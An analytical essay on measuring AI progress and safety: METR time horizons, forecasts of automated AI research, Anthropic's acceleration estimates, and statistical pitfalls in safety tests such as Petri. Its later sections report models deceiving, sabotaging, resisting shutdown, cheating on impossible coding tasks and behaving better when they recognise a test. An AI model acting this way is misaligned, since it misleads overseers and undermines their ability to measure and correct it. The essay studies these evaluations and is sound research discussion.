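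METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

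The March 2025 call has largely held, at least for tasks that a computer can score. Results from later models confirmed that growth since 2024 has been faster than the seven-month trend. METR was right at the time to treat the first six models as a hint and keep seven months as its headline figure.

### What critics say the horizon leaves out

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. The tasks are artificial in that they involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. Witkin also argues that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with these systems, and that results for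 software are weak evidence about general intelligence.

METR accepts much of this. It says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of a professional's work, because the people it timed were new to each task and real jobs are messier. It has also found that models do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. Measuring horizons at 99% success would take many more tasks, and the results would depend heavily on a few broken tasks. On the pace of growth, METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, and that it also found exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels.

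That reply works against objections to the level of the horizon. An unrealistic test can exaggerate what every model can do and still show correctly that newer ones are improving faster. It works less well if the gap between tests and real work is itself growing, as Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how AI companies use their own models. For 1 September 2026, Naam extrapolates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's trend, 133 times the estimate for real research work at OpenAI, which comes to about 12 minutes. (METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Naam derived it from scores on Epoch AI's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.)

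OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of internal research task. Fitting METR's kind of curve through them gives a rough time horizon for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

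The horizon doubles about every five months at 50% success, not far from METR's rate, but hardly changes at 80%. Two rates a month are little data for a curve, the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to the models. Still, the calculation shows how Naam and METR can look at the same period and disagree about whether progress is fast. Opus 4.5 showed the same split. Its 50% horizon was twice as long as the first estimate for GPT-5, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. A claim that progress has sped up or stalled therefore needs to include the success rate.

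Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem. To say that progress has sped up, one needs a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, and no such scale exists for AI capability. The time horizon gives a precise number of hours, but a step from 1 hour to 10 need not be the same amount of improvement as one from 100 hours to 1,000. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that it isn't, because people can divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces much more easily than a one-hour task. A model that handles week-long tasks may therefore need little extra ability to handle much longer ones, and the horizon could rise sharply while the underlying ability improved steadily.

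### How far forecasters moved after single releases

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By 5 March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra had raised the prediction to over 100 hours.

Most of the change came from assuming a faster slope, not from the single score. Opus 4.6 was at most about 70% above what the older trends predicted, and shifting the whole trend up by that much would raise the forecast from 24 hours to about 41. Growth from 12 hours in February to 100 in December means a doubling every 107 days, which is between METR's rates since 2023 and since 2024. Cotra had already raised the January forecast slightly because recent growth might be faster, and the Opus 4.6 result removed that doubt. Cotra also cited evidence from outside the series, such as AI agents that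 had written a web browser and a C compiler, and did not take the 12 hours literally.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, citing METR's re-estimate and Opus 4.6. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

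In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly but relied less on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and that people disagree strongly about whether the growth of time horizons should keep accelerating. They also began to take into account how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

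The largest move came less than three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the new forecast was METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

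A forecaster whose model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance should suspect the model, but also ask how reliable the report of that outcome is. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, so a high estimate could come from a modest speed-up. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 70% of the time if the speed-up were that large, and 15% of the time if it were smaller. A forecaster who gave the large speed-up a 4% chance before the report should then raise that to 16%, and one who already doubted the model and started at 20% should move to 54%.

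Lifland and colleagues got their earliest date, a median of February 2027, by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7. This method assumes that the estimate is correct. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and one of these used only company staff's reports of how much AI helps them. They therefore had other evidence for an earlier date, but their case for early 2027 rested almost entirely on METR's figure. They also said they had published quickly and had not reached firm conclusions about why their model was wrong.

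Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that outsiders could not check the figure because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. One sceptic wrote that the study "is missing too much", and Cotra called for far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought shorter forecasts were justified but put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. thezvi also asked whether forecasters were really so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability index, and argued that they should have made a large part of the change months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast their research was moving.

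## The claimed acceleration at Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because the model was skilled at hacking. The accompanying *System Card* (2026), which described the model's test results, reported that Mythos Preview lay above the trend line through its predecessors and that the company's progress had accelerated. This claim, which began with a single model, was later tested in the METR study that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts in November 2026.

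Anthropic had reason to measure the pace of AI progress because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace. The concern is that AI could help build better AI, which would then help even more. Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold, since hiring more people would also raise the pace. The overall pace is still worth tracking, because AI is unlikely to have doubled it if progress as a whole hasn't sped up.

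The company's earlier safeguard was a set of research tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could speed up research much. Recent models passed nearly all of them, so the trend had become more important.

### How the index and the slope ratio work

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, called the AECI. The index places models and tests on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the expected score is

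p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. A model doesn't need to take every test, because other models' results link the tests. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

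The formula also shows why C is hard to estimate for a very strong model. An error of one percentage point in a test score shifts the estimate about five times as much when the model scores 95% as when it scores 50%. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its index score has wide error bars.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that set a new record and chooses one of them as the breakpoint. It fits a straight line to the scores on each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means that the pace has doubled. The company tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. The slopes for the two ends of that range, in index points a year, were:

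| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio | New models after the breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Two |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | One |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so the difference comes almost entirely from the later ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview. If the later line connects just those two scores, a slope of 67.4 points a year means a rise of 11.3 points in 61 days. If the company had announced the same model two months later, the slope would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the ratio depended partly on how long the company took to announce the model.

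With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, about ten weeks earlier, the later line also has to fit Opus 4.6, which showed no sign of a speed-up. The longer period also makes the ratio less sensitive to errors. The later breakpoint gave the highest estimate, but also the least reliable one, because a 2-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the ratio by about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for the breakpoint at Opus 4.5.

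### Anthropic's checks and caveats

Anthropic removed groups of tests and models to see whether the ratio held up, and found it relatively stable. It also ran a walk-forward check on the whole index to learn whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. That is the right thing to check, but the card doesn't include the result, so readers can't tell how many ordinary releases would also have looked like breaks.

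The company said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of tests, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue with future models.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling of the pace, and gave four reasons:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the gains to human research, done without much help from the weaker models of the time.
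- The slope leading up to Mythos Preview reflects how that model was built. It can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. By Anthropic's calculation, doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as large a productivity gain.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself shrank when the company followed them up. Some of the work turned out to be reliable execution of a human's plan.

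The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders couldn't assess them. The productivity argument depends on an estimate that others dispute. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. ryan_greenblatt, whose estimates of METR's doubling time appeared earlier, put the factor at 1.75. The point about timing is sound, but it is no reassurance about the following months.

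### Opus 4.7 lands near the old line

Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card compared both models with a line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the usual error.

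The Mythos Preview card had estimated the slope of the earlier trend at 15.5 to 15.7 points. Both fits describe the period before Mythos Preview, so the difference must come from the tests, the calibration or the fitting method, not from any change in the past models.

With eight earlier models, the limit is 3.1 residual standard deviations, the same as for the library. The 5.8 points are significant if the earlier models typically lay within about 1.9 points of the line. They probably did, since Anthropic describes the old trend as steady. But the score for Mythos Preview was less accurate than the earlier ones, which raises the limit.

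The result for Opus 4.7 can be read as evidence against a new trend. If Anthropic's research as a whole had sped up a lot, its next model should have benefited. But Opus 4.7 scored about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, roughly where the old trend predicted. On this reading, Mythos Preview was a one-off deviation or a level shift, perhaps because it came from a larger and more expensive line of models than Opus.

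Anthropic held instead that Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio. The ratio uses only record-setting models, and Opus 4.7 didn't beat Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 also came out too soon to show how much Mythos Preview could help Anthropic's researchers.

Both arguments have some merit. Opus 4.7 was weak evidence about future progress, because nine days is far too short for one model to speed up the development of another. But the rule that excludes it is one-sided, because a model that falls short of the record never counts against an acceleration. Opus 4.7 did show that the jump hadn't carried over to Anthropic's other models. That made the ratio of 4.28 hard to believe as a description of the whole company's pace, but a smaller acceleration was still possible.

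### From the first estimate to METR's

More models and estimates followed in 2026. In August Anthropic published a risk report that described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

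The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

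Two later system cards also gave figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, puts them at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's own report came out on 5 November.

| Published in 2026 | Source | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | 1.86 to 4.28 times |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Under 2 times, counting only AI's effect |
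| About late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| November | METR | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |

Some of these numbers describe the index and others describe AI's effect on research, so they don't all measure exactly the same quantity. Still, none of the later central estimates was close to 4.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

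METR's overall judgement, a range of 1.3 to 3, was less precise than this interval. Varying the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest showed hardly any acceleration. A statistical interval covers the uncertainty within one analysis, but not the uncertainty about which analysis to choose.

### What the unreleased models added

METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR also counted newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

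The unreleased models helped to separate a level shift from a slope change. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once at Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models kept improving faster than that, so a single jump no longer fits the data.

A jump combined with a smaller change in slope fits the scores quite well. In an informal exercise in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster growth began ten weeks after the jump. dprkay noted that the errors were large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

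Over the next year, METR's trend would add about 29 points to the index. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one would add about 25, and the old slope would add about 15. So the scores already fit faster growth better than a jump alone, but it could take a year or more to tell the two faster trends apart. Even then, the 4-point gap between them would be smaller than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview departed from the old line.

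The added models also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and inferred that each shares an underlying system with the public model of the same date. If so, an unusually good or bad training run would affect both scores in a pair.

dprkay also suggested an explanation for Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have used less computing power for it than its own trend would imply, in which case its ordinary score wouldn't show that research was progressing at the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the overall acceleration, but that doesn't settle how much went into each model.

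### What could bias the estimate

The slope ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look like a bigger acceleration. Fyfe and colleagues made the same objection to measuring recent warming against a period that included a long plateau.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. If a faster baseline alone explained the drop, it would have to be 36% faster than the baseline used for the 1.9 ratio.

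The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in research that requires judgement. Infobae reports that METR thought it might have underestimated the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further.

Readers can judge only part of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow progress.

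Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that explaining what drives the acceleration could give others a roadmap, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

The secrecy makes the cause of the acceleration harder to check than the 1.9 figure itself. METR published the chart of scores, so dprkay could test another trend line. But METR also guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October was due to AI, and outsiders have little evidence for testing that guess. If the guess is right, AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), as the AI Futures Project calculated, and the interval for the total gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 for the part due to AI. That range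 includes Anthropic's threshold of 2. Cotra read the same report and Anthropic's policy, and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

Staff surveys don't resolve the question. By October, people using Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That implies progress 1.6 times as fast under the assumptions behind Anthropic's April calculation, or 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's. METR regarded the responses as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

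METR's explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one Anthropic gave in April. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share grew afterwards. Human research could therefore have caused the initial acceleration, and AI could have produced the later progress.

### Hacking skill and public tests

Evidence from cybersecurity, a narrower field, supported a real jump at Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

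In one of its own tests, Anthropic asked models to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but nearly every successful attempt used the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better and could use four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The number of successful attempts in the first version therefore overstated how many different attacks Mythos Preview could carry out.

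Critics using broad public measures placed Mythos Preview much closer to the trend. Naam converted the model's score to the scale of Epoch AI's public index and got a less impressive result. But Naam used an AI model for the conversion, and at least one older score on the chart didn't match the published value. METR's time horizon was little help in settling the dispute because it is unreliable above 16 hours.

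The two indexes may measure different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that Anthropic's index contains more programming and more tasks that a model carries out on its own, while the higher end of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Todd would pay most attention to Anthropic's, because programming and autonomous work matter more for a feedback loop in AI research. That is a good reason to use Anthropic's index for the company's own threshold, but not for a claim about AI progress in general. Anthropic's models could have been improving faster at programming without the same being true of all AI developers' models.

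### Which parts of the April call survived

Later evidence supports the direction of the claimed change. Anthropic's later models continued to improve faster than those before October 2025, and METR's interval excludes a ratio of 1. The evidence is better than it was in April mainly because it covers more models, including some not released outside the company.

The larger estimate, a ratio of 4.28, turned out to be too high. It is well above the top of METR's interval. If the index had kept rising by 67.4 points a year, it would have gained about 35 points between April and mid-October. It gained about 15 at METR's rate, and would have gained 8 at the old rate.

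The lower April estimate of 1.86 was almost identical to METR's 1.9. It came from the earlier breakpoint, which let the new slope cover a longer period and one more model. Some of the agreement is luck, since two new models are too few to estimate a slope accurately and METR's own alternatives range widely. Still, choosing the lower estimate because it used more data would have given a figure closer to the later result.

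The start date of the acceleration has become less certain. METR starts its faster period in October 2025, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, while dprkay's version still has a jump at Mythos Preview. The acceleration may have begun before Mythos Preview and only become visible with that model.

A reader in April could have made a reasonable estimate without the later data. After eight models with no visible break, the rule of succession gives a 10% chance of a break at the next one. If a score this far from the trend line is 12 times as likely with a break as without one, as in the earlier examples, the chance of a lasting change rises to 57%. The reader could then have justifiably said that something lasting had probably changed at Anthropic, and that its new pace was still unknown.

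## Checking whether an AI safety measure can show a trend at all

When Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic could compare its capability score with a line through the scores of eight earlier models. Safety measures, which concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do, rarely have that many earlier scores on one scale. Before testing for a break, an analyst has to check that the points belong to the same series.

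### What counts as one observation

Researchers often measure safety by putting a model in an invented situation, such as one where a company is about to shut it down, and recording whether it lies, sabotages its work or accepts the decision. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington policy institute, describes these as stress tests, not ordinary interactions. A 10% deception rate in such tests therefore doesn't mean that the model deceives 10% of its users.

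Each point in the trend is a whole model, and each simulated conversation is one trial of that model. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) averaged each of Anthropic's scores over about 1,250 conversations. The exercise covered six models, four from one company and two from the other, so it produced six points. More conversations would have made each point more accurate but would not have added any.

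In tests of resistance to misuse, each trial is a harmful request, and the score is usually the share that the model carries out. If a model gives in to 5% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, somebody who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who raises the limit from one attempt to ten will therefore measure a failure rate eight times as high for the same model. Bowman and colleagues tested with some external safety filters switched off, so their six scores describe the models and not the products built on them.

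Expert grades, such as a panel's marks for companies' safety practices, accumulate slowly. Each observation is one company's grade in one edition. A panel that meets twice a year needs four years to produce nine grades for one company, the same number as the counts in the library example. The series may also have to start again if the panel or questionnaire changes.

For incidents, each observation is the number of cases in a month or quarter. There may be many months of data, but few in which people used the same methods to find and publish incidents.

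### How Petri scores a model

Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, is a good test case because its methods are public and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A researcher writes a short scenario. In one, a hospital asks a model to review a patient's treatment, and a memo in the files reveals that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive care.
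2. An AI model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the files and tools. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
3. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversation and marks it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.
4. The researcher averages the marks over all scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the first results, Anthropic ran 14 models through 111 scenarios. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 scores for each model tested. The 25 scores for each scenario are not independent. If they all agreed, there would be only 111 independent observations, and the margin of error would be five times as large as one calculated from 2,775. The actual margin is between the two, because auditors and judges differ. Even when the same judge scored the same conversations twice,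 the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.75 to 0.85.

Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores are rarely useful, because they depend on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour. Differences between models tested on the same scenarios are more informative. For example, Sonnet 4.5 scored half as high as previous Claude models on cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also says it did not build Petri primarily as a benchmark.

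### When the test changes between releases

Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced changes to nearly every part of the test.

| | First results, October 2025 | Version 2, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 111 | 181, with many of the old ones rewritten |
| Auditor models | 5 | 2 |
| Judge models | 5 | 3 |
| Conversations per model tested | 555 | 362 |
| Scores per model tested | 2,775 | 1,086 |
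| Filter for unrealistic behaviour by the auditor | No | Yes |

None of the five models that had served as auditor and judge did so in the second round.

Suppose a model deceives the user in 10 of the original 111 scenarios, or 9.0%. If none of the 70 new scenarios invites deception, the same model now deceives the user in 10 of 181, or 5.5%. On a chart that joins the two results, the deception rate appears to fall by almost two fifths, although the model hasn't changed.

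A new judge can have the same effect. In the first round, o4-mini consistently gave lower scores for misaligned behaviour (acting against what developers or users intended) than the other judges. GPT-5 was more lenient than the other judges towards three OpenAI models, including itself, but agreed with them more closely about the remaining models. Researchers who keep the old conversations can correct for a change of judge by having the new judge rescore those conversations. If the scenarios or auditor change, they also have to run the old models again.

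Version 3 of Petri separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adapt each on its own. An add-on called Dish tests a model with the instructions and software that surround it in real use. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool has more than 170 built-in scenarios, and users can run all of them or any subset. Two published "Petri scores" may therefore come from different tests even if both used the same version.

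### When models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If newer models recognise tests more often, measured safety can improve while behaviour in real use stays the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 said it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its abilities.

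*SayDo* (2026), a safety test that includes models controlling simulated robots, suggests how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could change its score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suppose that the suspicion caused the whole difference. If the share of episodes with suspicion rose from 2% to 20%, as it did for o3, the overall unsafe rate would fall from 38.7% to 36.0%, a small false improvement. Even if the model suspected a test in every episode, the rate would fall only to 24%, so a larger fall would need another explanation.

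But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, because scenarios that look like tests may also be easier to refuse. Suspicion can also make a model less cautious. In one episode, the model reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a liquid despite the hazard, and it did.

Experiments that change a model's ability to recognize tests are better evidence of cause. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But being worse at noticing suspicious content might by itself make a model misbehave more.

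Petri 2 made its tests more realistic by rewriting scenarios and adding a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The rewritten scenarios alone cut it by 21.7% and the filter alone by 37.2%. But rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested.

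One measure, the rate of drastic action that nobody had asked for, did fall for several models. When Anthropic's researchers read the conversations, they found that the more realistic scenarios hid the temptation among ordinary material and that some models missed it. On a chart, those misses would have looked like better behaviour.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how realistic tests were by showing an AI judge a test conversation beside a real one and asking which was real. The judge would pick a perfect imitation half the time. It picked standard Petri tests 4.6% of the time, and tests built with real instructions, tools and code 32.8% of the time. The added realism did not significantly change the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks.

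That result is reassuring but limited. With 50 tests of each kind and a cheating rate near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a 20-point change. The improved tests were also still fairly easy to recognize as tests. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, using real materials left the win rate near zero, and also rewriting the scenario raised it only to 19.3%, because the situation itself looked like a test.

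Counting how often models say they are being tested also misses cases where they recognise a test but don't mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to separate test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal and stated measures were only weakly correlated across questions (below 0.19). A fall in stated awareness may therefore mean that models recognise fewer tests, or only that they mention them less. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and behaving differently are also only weakly linked, though its detailed evidence on behaviour comes from one model.

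### Training on the test and mixing companies

Developers can also improve a score by training on the test. Anthropic has had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and similar failures. This may make a model more honest in general, or only better at that kind of question.

Testing a model on scenarios that its developer has never seen can help distinguish a general improvement from one specific to the test. If deception falls from 20% to 5% on the public scenarios but only from 20% to 18% on the hidden ones, most of the improvement is specific to the test. Petri's built-in scenarios are public, so a developer could train on them even by accident.

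Plotting different companies' models as one line creates another false turn. Suppose one company's models have deceived users in 8% of tests for years, and another's in 3%. A chart of the newest model from either company will show a sharp improvement whenever the second company releases a model after the first, and a setback whenever the first releases one after the second.

Differences in how researchers run the models make this worse. In the first Petri results, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, which researchers ran through an outside service, often failed to use the simulated tools correctly. A model that can't work the tools can't use them to sabotage anything, so a low score may reflect a technical fault. Bowman and colleagues had more access to Anthropic's models than to OpenAI's, and more experience with them, so they aimed for broad impressions instead of precise comparisons.

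### When the score reaches zero

As models improve, many tests record no failures at all. A score of zero doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 150 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

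A model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 47% chance of passing 150 trials without a failure. If its successor has the same failure rate but fails once, a reader may mistake the first failure after a run of zeros for a reversal. Real progress can also go undetected, because models with true failure rates of 0.5% and 0.05% will often both score zero. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

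Those trials have to be independent. If the 150 trials consist of 15 scenarios run ten times each, and a model always reacts the same way to a given scenario, there are only 15 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 2% to 18%. Harder scenarios can raise the score above zero, but they start a new series unless the tester also runs the old models on them.

### Comparing counts of incidents

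Small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose a company records 4 incidents in one quarter and 9 in the next. If nothing has changed, each of the 13 incidents was equally likely to fall in either quarter. The chance of 9 or more in the second quarter is then 1,093/8,192, or 13%. Including equally large differences in the other direction doubles this, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.27. The second count would have to reach 13 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

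Even a significant rise may have nothing to do with how the models behave, because a published count is the product of four things:

published cases = incidents per run × number of runs × share found × share published

Suppose a company's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) cause one incident per million runs. In the first quarter there are 20 million runs and so 20 incidents. The company finds 40% of them and publishes half of those, which gives 4 cases. In the next quarter there are 30 million runs and 30 incidents, and the company finds 50% and publishes 60% of those. The published count rises to 9, though the agents are as safe as before.

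METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much disclosure can affect incident counts. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of the 21 taken from Anthropic's system cards, 13 involve Mythos Preview, 7 involve Opus 4.7 and 1 involves Opus 4.6. The difference between 1 and 13 has a p-value of 0.002, but it may show only that one card described more incidents in enough detail to list. In its own tests, METR identified more than 100 solutions that involved cheating but included only the 18 cases it found most interesting. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

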